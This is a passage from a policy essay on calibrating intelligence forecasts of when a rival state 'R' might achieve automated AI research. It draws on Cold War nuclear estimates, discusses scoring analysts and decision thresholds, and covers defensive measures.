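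Such a scheme could distinguish the Canadian pattern from the survey pattern fairly quickly. Among 30 independent events that analysts each gave a 10% chance, about three should happen if the analysts are well calibrated, and nine or ten if they are like the officials in the survey. A calibrated team would see seven or more happen only about 3% of the time, while a team like the officials would see six or fewer about 11% of the time. The chance that none of the 30 happens is 4% for a calibrated team and 79% for a team as underconfident as the Canadian formula implies.

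The questions need to cover different subjects, though, and not all depend on one company's next model. Good results would not prove the analysts right about automated research. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk. The scores would show whether events in R happen about as often as the analysts' percentages imply, which is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the 2028 estimate.

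The cost would be small. Friedman and his partners needed about 20 minutes per class to run a survey, process the results and give every official individual feedback, and he has published the code. His surveys were mostly about facts he could check at once, but an agency would also need people to write the questions about R and determine the outcomes. That would take longer but would still be much cheaper than most ways of collecting intelligence.

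### Whether the old records apply to AI

Errors in the old forecasts are better measured as a share of the forecast period, as in the range for R, than in years. This addresses the objection that errors of several years mean little for AI, because missiles and bombs took decades while AI models become outdated in months. Errors can still be large by this measure. In July 1949, US agencies thought the first Soviet atomic bomb was most likely four years away, and the test came eight weeks later.

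Rapid progress also leaves less time to correct a mistake. Arnold worries that a breakthrough could happen before a rival had a clear picture of it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence, though one of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could be days or weeks. The historical record cannot settle this because none of the weapons in it helped design its successor. An agency should assign probabilities to the length of that interval separately, rather than include it only implicitly in the estimated date.

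Software is also harder to see than a missile silo. According to an essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, British and American aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb on paper filters, and some senior US officials still doubted the result. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. Satellites can photograph data centres, but not the algorithms inside them. Arnold points to DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Its developers credited the model partly to better algorithms.

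This objection rules out some of the old successes as a guide. US analysts were good at describing Soviet missiles after tests began, but R's unreleased systems can't be observed in that way. Analysts were much worse at predicting what Soviet leaders would decide and whether engineers would solve a problem, and those failures may be more relevant. Yet the nuclear estimates improved around 1960 mainly for countries where satellites were of little help, so estimates can improve for reasons other than better photographs.

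Estimates of a rival's AI are easier to check than estimates of secret weapons, because companies keep releasing their products. Arnold notes that leading Chinese firms increasingly publish open models, which anyone can study. An agency can therefore find out every few months whether it was right about R's previous model, which analysts of Soviet missiles could rarely do. But R may stop releasing models just when they become important. A good record on public models would then encourage the agency to put too much trust in its estimates of systems it had never seen.

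Secret successes create an error that is harder to notice. Suppose 10% of a certain kind of programme succeed, but outsiders discover only half of the successes before they close the record. An agency that correctly gives each programme a 10% chance will appear to have overestimated, because only 5% are recorded as successes. If it recalibrates to that record, it will lower its next estimate to 5%, half the true rate. The agency should rescore old forecasts when new evidence appears, and in the meantime show how the scores would change if some of the apparent failures were hidden successes. Outside researchers also cannot count some correct warnings, because those warnings remain classified.

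For many decisions, every estimate between 0.8% and 43% leads to the same choice, so the range can be useful even if a minister complains that it is too wide. If the loss from missing R's success would be 200 times the expense of collecting more intelligence, the threshold for collecting it is about 0.5%, and every figure in the range is above that. If striking on a false alarm would do at least as much harm as missing a warning, the threshold for striking is 50% or more, and every figure is below it. Mandel and Barnes concede that underconfident forecasts are less informative, though they think overconfidence usually does more harm in intelligence.

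Defensive measures can also reduce the need for a precise estimate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the US AI industry more resilient. Mazarr wants stronger infrastructure, better cybersecurity, and promises by both powers not to attack each other's AI. Much of this would be worth having even if R failed. These measures cost money, and hiding or hardening data centres could look to R like preparation for a race, which Hendrycks and Khoja warn against. But a government can begin with the measures that also protect against ordinary hackers.

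The choice of record matters for actions with thresholds between those extremes, such as an expensive emergency programme or a cyberattack on R's data centres. For these actions, the minister should ask which past forecasts the agency used to check its 10% estimate, and what evidence in the next few months would raise that estimate above 20%.
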